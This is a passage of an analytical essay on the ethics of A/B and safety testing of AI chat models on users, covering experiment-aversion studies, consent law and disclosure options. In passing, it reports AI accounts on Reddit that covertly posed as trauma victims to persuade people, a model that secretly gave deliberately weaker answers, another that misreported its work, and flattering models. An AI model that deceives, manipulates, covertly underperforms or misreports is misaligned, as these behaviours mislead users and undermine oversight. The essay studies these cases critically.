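
| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A plus B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
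| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

Dislike of the policies could account for practically all the objections to the experiments if nobody objected to both policies, but some people surely did. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario, and used the correlation between their ratings (0.33) to pair ratings from the original data. The lower rating in each pair averaged 3.44 and the experiments averaged 3.48, so no aversion to experiments remained.

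The effect did remain in the hospital and drug scenarios, but Dietvorst and colleagues think those scenarios have other flaws. The director who runs the experiment has two possibly life-saving reminders and, for no stated reason, gives each patient only one. The doctor who runs a drug trial appears unsure how to treat patients, unlike the doctor who prescribes a drug.

### Asking the same people about all three options

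In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them, side by side. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. Across all five, 24 percent objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy.

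This is stronger evidence than the first study, and the comparison favored the experiment. Ratings contain random error, so someone who thinks equally well of two policies will sometimes rate one lower by accident. Taking the lower of the two ratings therefore makes the less popular policy look worse than it is.

Participants were also divided. Across the scenarios, 44 percent ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37 percent ranked it as the best. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 59 percent ranked the experiment best, yet its average rating was the lowest because the others disliked it strongly. A company could therefore run a test that most of its users favor and still anger many of the rest.

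The scenario about self-driving cars, the closest to a test of an AI model, was the exception. The experiment scored 3.62 and the less popular policy 3.31, but 16 percent of participants still objected only to the experiment.

### What later replications found

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) summarises seven further studies with 5,200 people. One repeated an original study exactly, and the other six varied the wording, the countries and how participants were recruited. Only the exact repeat found that people were averse to experiments, according to *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a news item from Aarhus University, which employs Mažar's two co-authors.

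In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the other six studies changed too much at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, read about past actions instead of present ones, and answered six questions instead of one. Answers to some of those questions did show an aversion to experiments. The long descriptions may also have bored participants into answering carelessly, which would make any real difference harder to detect.

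The exact repeat makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. The other six suggest that the result depends on details of wording that nobody has yet isolated. A chat company therefore can't predict from these studies how its users would react to a particular announcement, and would have to try the wording on some of them first. Simonsohn similarly recommends surveying users about whether they would accept each policy before testing it.

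### When one version may be harmful

Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose policies that people found acceptable, and none of their scenarios involved a chat service. A safety test compares a familiar version with one that may be dangerous, and the two theories make different predictions about how people would react to such a test.

If Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn are right, people who would accept a new version as a general release will also accept a test of it, and people who would reject the release will reject the test slightly less strongly. But neither the company nor its users know in advance whether the new version is harmful, so users have to judge the test by its description. "We are trying out an updated model" and "we are checking whether a new model gives worse answers to suicidal people" could describe the same test, but the second will probably upset more people.

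The objection to the drug story also applies here. A company that announces a safety test reveals that it has doubts about the new model. It can keep those doubts to itself by releasing the model to everybody, and may get fewer complaints even though it exposes far more people.

Users can also disagree about which version is worse. Some people couldn't stand GPT-4o's flattery, while others felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced it. If 10 percent of users reject one version, 15 percent reject the other and nobody rejects both, 25 percent will have a reason to object to a test comparing the two.

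If Meyer and colleagues are right, some people will object even when both versions are safe, so the number of objections will be a poor measure of the danger. The researchers worry that decision-makers who expect such a reaction will either skip the experiment or run it in secret. Meyer told the science magazine Nautilus that policies should rest on evidence, not on the intuitions of whoever runs a company or hospital.

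Skipping the experiment could harm far more people than running it. In the earlier example of a 20 percent rise in a rare harm, the test harmed about 86 extra people, while releasing the same version to 900 million users would harm about 126,000.

All these surveys asked people about hypothetical decisions that didn't affect them. Disputes over real tests show how people react when a test affects them or a service they use. But these disputes reveal only the reactions of people who speak up, and the public usually learns about the test and its effects on people at the same time.

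### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread through its news feed. It left out some of the cheerful posts by friends for one group and some of the gloomy posts for another. For two control groups, it left out posts at random.

In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer cheerful posts used only about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. That is even smaller than the effect of hidden persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues. But the Facebook researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. The average also can't show whether a few depressed users got worse.

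Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014. They wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when opening an account. Cornell University had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

After a public outcry, PNAS published a statement of concern in July but did not retract the paper. The journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US government's rules for research on people, but said the company's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting participants opt out.

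Simonsohn argues that people were angry because Facebook gave users sadder feeds, and that they would have been angrier if it had done this to everyone. Meyer and colleagues list the case among several in which the public seemed to object to the comparison itself. The outcry can't show which explanation is right, because people learned about the sadder feeds, the experiment and the missing consent all at once. The wording may have mattered too. Simonsohn describes Facebook as prioritising negative posts, which sounds worse than leaving out some positive ones.

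### The University of Zurich's study on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did more to hide their experiment. To test how well AI could change people's minds in a natural setting, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

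Forum members did not know they were arguing with a machine, even though the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

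A university ethics committee had reviewed the plans in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators later complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

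The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

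In this case the policy was objectionable with or without an experiment. People would have minded about as much if a company had filled the forum with fake trauma survivors for advertising. The theory in *Critical Condition* explains the reaction well, so the case is weak evidence that people dislike randomized tests. Velez and colleagues also hid persuasive instructions from people, but those people had agreed to take part in a study and knew they were talking to a chatbot.

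### Claude Code's plan-mode test

In plan mode, Claude Code writes a plan that the programmer can correct before the agent changes any files. In March 2026, a paying user noticed that the plans had become shorter and asked to be able to opt out of this kind of testing. An Anthropic engineer replied that a few thousand users had the strictest variant of the test, and that the test had ended.

In this dispute, the company changed how a product worked for some customers to see whether the change was an improvement. That is closer to the tests chat companies run all the time than the Facebook study, which tried to make users sad, or the Zurich study, which invented a victim.

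One objection is that people who pay for a professional tool build their working habits around it. If the tool's plans change overnight, a programmer may spend hours rewriting instructions that didn't cause the problem. Companies can reply that software changes constantly and customers expect it to. A test also limits a bad change to a few thousand people and makes it easy to undo, while an ordinary update reaches everyone. These are good reasons to test changes, but they don't explain why the company couldn't tell people about the test.

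The plan is also a safeguard. Suppose the agent intends to delete an old database table that another program still uses. A long plan may mention this while a short one may leave it out, and the programmer then approves a deletion they would have stopped. In that case, the test reduced the information people had for supervising the agent, as well as changing the style of its output. But many people skim long plans, so a short plan may protect them better if they read it in full. Only a comparison can show which length protects people better, and it would have to count mistakes that reached the code as well as measure how satisfied people were.

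Defenders of undisclosed tests can also argue that an announcement would have changed the result, because programmers who knew that Anthropic was testing shorter plans would have read them more suspiciously. But the user asked for an opt-out, which is a smaller demand than notice of each test. Anthropic could offer a general setting that keeps an account out of experiments without revealing anything about a particular test.

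An opt-out setting would interfere little with the company's test if people chose it before the software assigned them to an arm. If 10 percent of users opted out, the company would have to draw from about 11 percent more users to fill the same arms, and the arms would still be comparable. However, the results would apply only to people willing to take part, and those who opt out may well be the most demanding customers.

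Letting people leave in the middle of a test is more likely to skew the results, because those with the worst plans are the most likely to leave. The company would have to keep counting them in their original group and record why they left.

A test like this with only a few thousand users in an arm can justify changing the length of plans, but it can't show that the change is safe in rare and serious cases.

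### Hidden restrictions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a larger outcry in June 2026 over hidden limits on its new model, which were not part of a randomized test. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers, with no sign to users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. For requests about cybersecurity or biology, the product openly switched to a less powerful model.

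Anthropic had disclosed the hidden restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics found the paragraph within hours of the release. The company had argued that the restriction avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. It soon apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the restriction visible, though it did not promise to remove the restriction.

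The critics had different objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion", and making the restriction visible addresses at least the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while stopping others from doing so, which an on-screen notice does not address.

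The rule applied to every user, so the anger was not about random assignment. The case supports the view that people react to what a company does to them. But they may object to the secret weakening of answers itself, in which case the lesson also applies to an A/B test that secretly gives one group a weaker model.

### Four different complaints

"They experimented on us" can mean at least four things, and a company that responds to the wrong one will not satisfy anybody.

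People may object to not being asked even when the new version is better. The plan-mode user wanted a way to opt out of tests, and ending one test did not provide that. The surveys suggest that only some people feel strongly about this, since 18 percent of participants who read about an experiment mentioned consent or notice unprompted. Others may have cared but written about something else.

People can complain about getting a worse product even if the change reaches everyone or the company told them beforehand. Restoring the old version usually resolves the complaint. The complaint is stronger when customers are paying, because those given the worse version pay the same price as those given the better one.

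**Users may be unable to tell a fault from a test.** A user who gets a bad answer may have written a poor prompt, met a bug, been placed in an experiment or had bad luck. When Claude Code users complained of worse results in April 2026, some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that the company denied this and pointed to a lower default effort setting, which it had mentioned in its list of updates and in a pop-up. But the setting was not the whole explanation. One researcher had set the effort to the maximum and still got sloppy work, and Anthropic's later postmortem also found a memory bug.

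When a test is secret, this doubt spreads far beyond the people affected. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the company secretly weakens another 0.03 percent. A million answers would then include 20,000 ordinary failures and 300 weakened answers. Users can't tell them apart, so for each answer the company weakened, about 67 others come under suspicion.

A company can reduce the doubt by telling users in both arms that a test is running, without saying who has which version. It could also publish a list of finished tests with dates, so that people who had trouble can check whether a test running at the time might have caused it.

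Being harmed is the most serious complaint and the one people are least likely to make. Someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion may not recognise the harm, and may never learn that other users had a safer version. The volume of protest doesn't show how much harm a test has done either. A restriction on three requests in 10,000 caused an uproar within hours because those affected were AI researchers with large audiences, who understood what the company had done. A test that made a model slightly worse for people in a mental health crisis could affect more people and produce no public complaint.

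## When a live safety test needs consent

One reason for a company to test a new version on users without asking them is that the alternative to the test may be worse. This is a better reason than a lack of complaints, which doesn't show that the company was right not to ask.

### The argument from universal rollout

Michelle Meyer, whose surveys found that people object to experiments, had earlier defended companies that run them. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) points out that the law requires trials before release for new drugs and some medical devices, but couldn't feasibly require them for most changes that companies, doctors and lawmakers make. Meyer concludes that they should keep testing what they do, and are sometimes morally obliged to. Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people mistakenly find it more suspicious to randomize users between two versions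 than to give everyone one of them untested. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) introduces a newspaper article written with Christopher Chabris, in which they argue that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one practice on everybody.

In the earlier example, version B raises the rate of a rare harm by 0.014 percentage points. A test with 616,000 users in the treatment arm harms about 86 extra people. Releasing B to 100 million users without testing it first harms 14,000 extra people over the same length of time. If the test misses the problem one time in five, and the company releases B whenever that happens, the expected total is about 2,900, including the people harmed during the test.

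If the company would otherwise be certain to release B untested, the test prevents 11,200 cases on average (80 percent of 14,000) and causes 86. The test therefore reduces expected harm even when an untested release is unlikely, as long as its chance is above 86/11,200, or about 0.8 percent.

The test is also safer for each user than an untested release. Before assignment, each user has a 0.6 percent chance of being placed in the treatment arm, so the test adds less than one in a million to their risk, while an untested release adds about one in 7,000. A user who understood this would presumably choose the test. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* lists hypothetical consent, meaning consent that people would have given if asked, among the ways to respect participants who weren't asked. But it also ranks informed consent above not informing people, and not informing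 them above deceiving them.

### Where the argument fails

These figures only compare testing with not testing, so they justify running the test but not keeping it secret. If a test on volunteers would give the same answer, the company would still avoid most of the 14,000 cases, and the 86 people would at least have accepted the risk. A company that wants to skip consent must also show that asking for it would spoil the measurement.

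Field researchers often rely on that second claim. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* quotes the economists Barrett and Carter on trials that assign whole communities, so that individuals don't know they are in an experiment. One example is the phased introduction of Progresa, a Mexican welfare programme. Barrett and Carter accept that keeping people unaware protects the result, but they call the loss of each person's right to consent ethically questionable.

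The argument also assumes that B would otherwise have gone to everyone. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on its internal tests, so giving the model to users just to measure how often it misreports its work would have exposed them to a risk that no one would otherwise have faced.

Testing many candidates also weakens the argument, especially for a small service. Suppose a service with 2 million users tests three candidates one after another, each as harmful as B and each on 616,000 users. The tests would harm about 259 extra people, nearly as many as the 280 who would be harmed if the service released one of the candidates untested.

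The argument fails if a company makes B worse on purpose. For example, the simplest way to find out whether a safety filter does any good is to switch it off for a random group. Those users would have kept the filter without the test, so the test doesn't spare anyone a worse release. The company should ask for volunteers unless it has a real reason to think the filter does harm. The same applies to the hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' trial and the gloomier feeds at Facebook.

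A test can also lose its justification while running. If B doubles the rate of harm, a sequential test would stop after about 26,000 users in the treatment arm, with about 18 extra people harmed. If the company ignores the alarm and continues to 616,000 users to get a more precise estimate, another 413 people are harmed, although the company could already have decided.

A test can also expose users to avoidable harm when B is the safer version. If B would lower the rate of harm by 0.014 percentage points, keeping 616,000 users on the old version means 86 more of them are harmed. That is a fair risk while nobody knows which version is safer. Once the company knows, it needs users' agreement to keep them on the old version for months to study long-term effects.

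### US rules on research

The Common Rule is the US government's main regulation on research with human participants. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that tests its own product with its own money normally falls outside it. It also defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a test run only to decide on a release may not count as research.

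The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical investigations of the products it regulates, whoever funds them. A company testing a chatbot that legally counts as a medical device could therefore need a review board's approval. Since a 2023 rule change, FDA regulations have let boards waive consent for some minimal-risk investigations, using five criteria that match the Common Rule's.

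*Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* sets out these criteria. A board may waive consent if:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without identifiable data, if they use such data;
4. the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
5. participants will get further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

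Most companies don't have to meet this standard, but it is useful for judging their tests. A test of shorter paragraphs would easily meet it, but a test for a rise in psychosis probably would not. The extra risk averages only 1.4 in 10,000 across all users, but if it falls entirely on the most vulnerable 1 percent, their extra risk is 1.4 percent. Psychosis is also far more serious than the harm people risk in a routine medical or psychological examination, which is one of the Common Rule's reference points for "minimal" risk.

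Whether a test meets the second criterion depends on what it measures. *Increasing STEM undergraduate participation in innovative activities* reports on an innovation contest whose participants didn't know they were being studied. The university's review board waived consent because students might have performed differently if they had known. A company could make the same case for testing whether a model flatters users or covertly persuades them, but hardly for testing whether it invents facts.

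In medicine, the typical case for waiving consent is a comparison of two treatments that competent doctors already use widely, when nobody knows which is safer. A comparison of two models that a company already offers is similar, but a comparison with an unreleased model is not, because that model has no record of ordinary use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does require consent for some live tests, but the rule covers few chat services. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Articles 60 and 61 apply to companies that test "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. With a few exceptions, such a company must:

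- submit a test plan to a national authority and get its approval, which in most cases it may assume after 30 days without an answer;
- obtain informed consent from each participant, after explaining the test's aims, possible inconvenience and expected length;
- let participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and delete their data on request;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
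- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more;
- report serious incidents, and remove the danger immediately or suspend the test;
- make sure that people can reverse and disregard what the system produces.

The last condition suits a bank's credit decision, which staff can redo, but a chat company can't take back advice that a user has already followed.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, grading students, assessing credit and sorting emergency calls, but not general conversation. The list includes emotion recognition only when the system uses biometric data such as a face, so a classifier that infers despair from typed text does not meet the definition.

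The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that before the amendment, companies could use this testing procedure only for systems that were high-risk because of their purpose. The procedure now also covers AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including the one on medical devices. Testing a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore require the test subjects' consent, but testing a general chatbot would not require consent just because many depressed people use it.

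Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this delay significant. The consent rule therefore took effect before the rules that define which systems it covers, and it isn't clear how authorities will apply it in the meantime.

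### Health data and profiling

EU data protection law governs what companies do with personal data but does not directly govern which model they offer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) shows how a company can justify product testing under this law. Google relies on its "legitimate interests" to measure how its services perform and to learn which new models should answer which requests. It asks for consent only for certain features, such as Memory. Users may have the right to object to the processing of their data.

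Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A safety test can create health data when a classifier labels someone as possibly suicidal or psychotic. Such labelling may also count as profiling, which under the GDPR includes using software to evaluate a person's health or behaviour.

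As a result, a company may need explicit consent to label a user as suicidal but not to give that user a model that might make things worse. It could reduce the legal difficulty by labelling replies instead of people, recording only which rule a reply broke. But then it could not easily count each user once, or contact people later to find out whether they were harmed.

### What users have already agreed to

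OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for users outside Europe do not mention experiments or A/B tests. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' legal documents, shows the same text on 21 October 2026 in its record *OpenAI Terms of Use*. OpenAI reserves the right to change its services, and promises 30 days' notice only of changes to the terms themselves that materially harm users. Its privacy policy comes closest to mentioning testing. ConductAtlas quotes it as allowing OpenAI to use data to "conduct research, for example to develop new features".

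OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* don't mention experiments either, but their promise of notice is broader. It covers "changes that materially adversely impact you", and its heading refers to both the terms and the services. A user could argue that this includes a switch to a more dangerous model. OpenAI could reply that it ran the test because it didn't know whether the model was more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) say that its services "are novel and will change". The company may modify the services at any time without notice, which seems broad enough to cover giving some users a new version. Google's notice for Gemini says that human reviewers check some chats for low-quality, inaccurate or harmful responses, and describes this as a way to improve its services and keep them safe.

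All three companies let users limit the use of their chats for training. These settings control what happens to a conversation afterwards and don't affect which version the user gets. Someone who has refused every use of their data can still end up in a treatment arm, and the company may then be less able to see how the new version responded to them.

The terms also put much of the risk on users. Outside Europe, OpenAI limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic has a similar limit based on six months. In Europe, OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. The company would have difficulty arguing that a harm was unforeseeable if it had already been testing for that harm.

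### Bills and lawsuits

No bill or lawsuit in 2025 or 2026 seems to have dealt specifically with undisclosed model tests. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts US chatbot bills under headings such as transparency, age checks, content safety, harm prevention and data protection. Some bills call for risk assessments or independent audits, which could cover a company's experiments without naming them.

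A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). Both arms of a test presumably have to meet this requirement, so a covered platform could not switch off the protocol for one arm.

EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a US privacy group, would stop companies from training chatbots on people's input without their knowledge or consent. That would restrict what a company does with the conversations from a test, but not the test itself. Vermont Legislature's *H.784* (2026) defines "affirmative consent" as requiring a clear act by the user in response to a separate request in plain language, so accepting general terms would not be enough. This definition would matter more if lawmakers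 applied it to experiments.

JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* cites a law firm's analysis of 284 AI cases filed between 2020 and 2025, in which the fastest-growing group of cases against companies that use chatbots concerns recording. Plaintiffs in these cases argue that a chatbot that records visitors without adequate consent is an illegal wiretap. A chat company records users in both arms of a test in the same way, so this argument offers little to someone harmed by the new version.

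That person would have a clearer claim under EPIC's bill, which treats chatbots as products and sets out liability for injuries. But the records of a safety test could then become evidence that the company knew of a danger, which might discourage companies from testing. A court or legislature could counter this by treating a company that failed to test as more at fault than one that tested and stopped.

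### Ways to inform or ask users

A company has more choices than full consent or silence.

| Option | What it gives users | What it costs the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| General notice in the terms | Very little, since few people read them | Almost nothing |
| Standing opt-out | A way to avoid all tests | A small loss of users, mostly the wary ones |
| Opt-in test group | A choice to try unfinished versions | Results from enthusiasts |
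| Consent with the arm concealed | A choice based on the purpose and risks | Volunteer bias and some change in behaviour |
| Later disclosure | A chance to get help and correct false beliefs | Little now, perhaps more in later tests |

A notice in the terms would at least be honest, but a message in the app during a test would tell people much more. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* separates informing people from asking their permission, so deciding not to ask still leaves open whether to inform them.

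Letting users opt out has a precedent in medical trials that randomize which drug doctors prescribe as a matter of policy. An individual patient can refuse a change of medication without affecting anyone else, so *Cluster randomised trials of prescribing policy* discusses whether researchers still need each patient's formal consent in advance. A chat user could refuse a new version just as easily, but only if they know about the test, so an opt-out hidden deep in the settings protects almost nobody.

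Opt-in groups already exist. People who join Google Workspace Experiments get early access to AI features in products such as Gmail and Docs, and Google (2026) tells them which data it collects. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 also gave some people the model early, but it isn't clear whether the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised in May 2025 ever took place as described.

An opt-in group also needs its own control arm, so a randomly chosen half of its members should stay on the old version without knowing it.

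OpenAI also promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. This promise covers launches, so people in an A/B test before a launch may get no such explanation.

Telling users about a test afterwards is appropriate when advance notice would ruin it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that A/B tests on social media usually carry minimal risk. For sensitive topics or possibly manipulative methods, it suggests using a platform that the researchers control, where they can ask for consent or explain the study afterwards. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* recommends that researchers also ask whether participants suffered distress, compensate those who did, and let people withdraw their data.

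Letting users withdraw their data after they learn what happened could distort the result. Suppose 431 users were harmed under version A and 517 under version B. If a third of those harmed under B withdraw their data, only 345 remain and B looks safer than A. The company should therefore finalize an anonymous count of outcomes in each arm before telling anyone. It should also send the explanation to both arms, with information about where to get help, because a message sent only to B's users could alarm those who weren't harmed.

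### When volunteers are unlike other users

Companies could avoid most of these compromises by testing only on people who have given informed consent. The main scientific objection is that the people most at risk may not volunteer. Suppose 1 percent of users are vulnerable, and 5 percent of them would join a trial, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that B raises the rate of harm among vulnerable users by 3 percentage points and harms nobody else.

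| | All users | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100,000 | 19,850 |
| Vulnerable people | 1,000 (1 percent) | 50 (0.25 percent) |
| Extra people harmed if everyone gets B | 30 | 1.5 |
| Rise in the overall rate of harm | 0.030 points | 0.0076 points |

The trial measures about a quarter of the true effect on the population. Randomization doesn't correct this, because it balances the two arms without making them resemble the people who stayed out. With a non-inferiority margin of 0.014 points, a large enough trial would probably pass B, even though the true rise is twice the margin.

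The trial also needs more people. If 7 percent of vulnerable users come to harm under A and 10 percent under B, a test on a random sample of all users needs about 148,000 people in each arm, while the trial needs about 589,000 in each. At these rates of volunteering, the company would have to invite about 5.9 million users. Velez and colleagues enrolled fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they emailed, and at that rate the company would have to invite more than a billion. A company inviting its own users inside the app would surely do better, but a 20 percent volunteering rate may still be optimistic.

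If the company can tell which users are vulnerable, it can correct for those who don't volunteer. It would estimate the rise among vulnerable volunteers (3 points) and multiply it by vulnerable people's share of all users (1 percent), which gives the right answer of 0.03 points. This works only if vulnerable people who volunteer react to B the same way as those who don't. They may not, since someone well enough to read and answer an invitation may also be better able to question bad advice.

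Volunteer bias can also make a trial overstate the rise. People in distress may be more interested than others in a trial about well-being. If 20 percent of vulnerable users and 5 percent of the rest join, the trial shows a rise of 0.117 points, almost four times the true figure. A company can't know whether its trial overstates or understates the rise without comparing volunteers with everyone else.

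An opt-out distorts the result much less than recruiting volunteers does. Suppose 10 percent of all users opt out, including 30 percent of vulnerable ones. The rise among those who remain is 0.023 points, about a fifth below the true figure, while the trial of volunteers came out three quarters below it. When the company expects B to be no worse, a release test with clear notice and an easy opt-out gives people a choice and stays mostly accurate. When the company has specific reasons to think B is dangerous, lost accuracy is a weaker argument against asking for consent first, because the test exposes strangers to a risk the company already suspects.

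### Minors and people in crisis

Consent works badly for some of the people who most need protection. OpenAI's terms allow users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18, so a random sample of ChatGPT users will include teenagers unless the company excludes them. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT has not agreed to a study of whether a new version gives worse advice about self-harm.

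People in crisis may have little time to consider a request for consent, a problem hospitals also face. The SafeBoosC-III trial tested brain monitoring in extremely premature babies and had to begin within six hours of birth. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* warns that so little time may make parents' consent less valid and reduce the number who take part. The trial allowed hospitals to ask parents beforehand, ask them after treatment had begun, or let them opt out. Of the 61 centres that supplied data, 43 used only prior consent.

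A chat company has less excuse for not asking beforehand, since it can plan its test months ahead. It could ask users while they are well whether they would accept a new version during a crisis, and remind them how to change their answer. Asking in the middle of a conversation about suicide would be worse than not asking, because the person may not be able to weigh the request and it would interrupt them when they need help.

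Leaving minors and people in crisis out of the test protects them only during the test. If the company then releases B to everyone, these users get a version that nobody has tested on people like them. It would be safer to keep them on A after the general release until separate evidence supports moving them to B. That evidence could come from offline evaluations, expert review, and then a small live test with parents' consent for minors and advance consent from adults.

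Like subgroups, exclusions should depend only on what the company knew before the test, such as age or earlier conversations. Some crises will still begin during the test. The software can move people from B to a safer model whenever they need it, as long as the analysis still counts them in B's arm.

### Safeguards that do not depend on consent

A reckless test is unacceptable even with users' consent, and a test that can reasonably go ahead without consent still needs other safeguards. The company should first run offline evaluations and replay past traffic, then begin the live test only if version B looks no worse on the most serious harms. If OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results from simulated conversations about self-harm when it began the live test, it exposed users to a risk it had reason to suspect. A smaller test that excluded people with recent signs of self-harm would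 have been easier to justify, although it would have provided little evidence about the risk to those people.

Someone who has no stake in the release should review the plan. Reviewers need to see the definition of the harm, the margin, the exclusions and the stopping rule. They should also see how many people the test could harm, because "up to 86 extra people if B is 20 percent worse" is easier to judge than a significance level. A company's reviewers need the power to refuse a test, which the Zurich ethics committee lacked because its advice on the Reddit study was not binding.

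The decision to stop a test needs similar independence. In medical trials, a separate committee often watches the results while the people running the trial remain blinded. A chat company could give such a committee access to both arms' results and let it restore the old version without the product team's permission. The company could also require a pause after any serious incident, as Article 60 does when the danger can't be removed immediately.

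People who are harmed also need help and perhaps compensation. Article 60 makes companies liable under the applicable law for damage that their tests cause. A chat company outside the Act's scope could voluntarily accept similar liability and exempt harm during a test from the $100 limit in its terms.

These safeguards take time and money. If a company needs six weeks of review to give B to 616,000 people but no review to release it to 100 million, it may skip the test. Such a policy would repeat Meyer's A/B illusion by treating a test as more suspect than an untested release. The review should therefore cover every major version change, whether or not the company plans to test it on users first.
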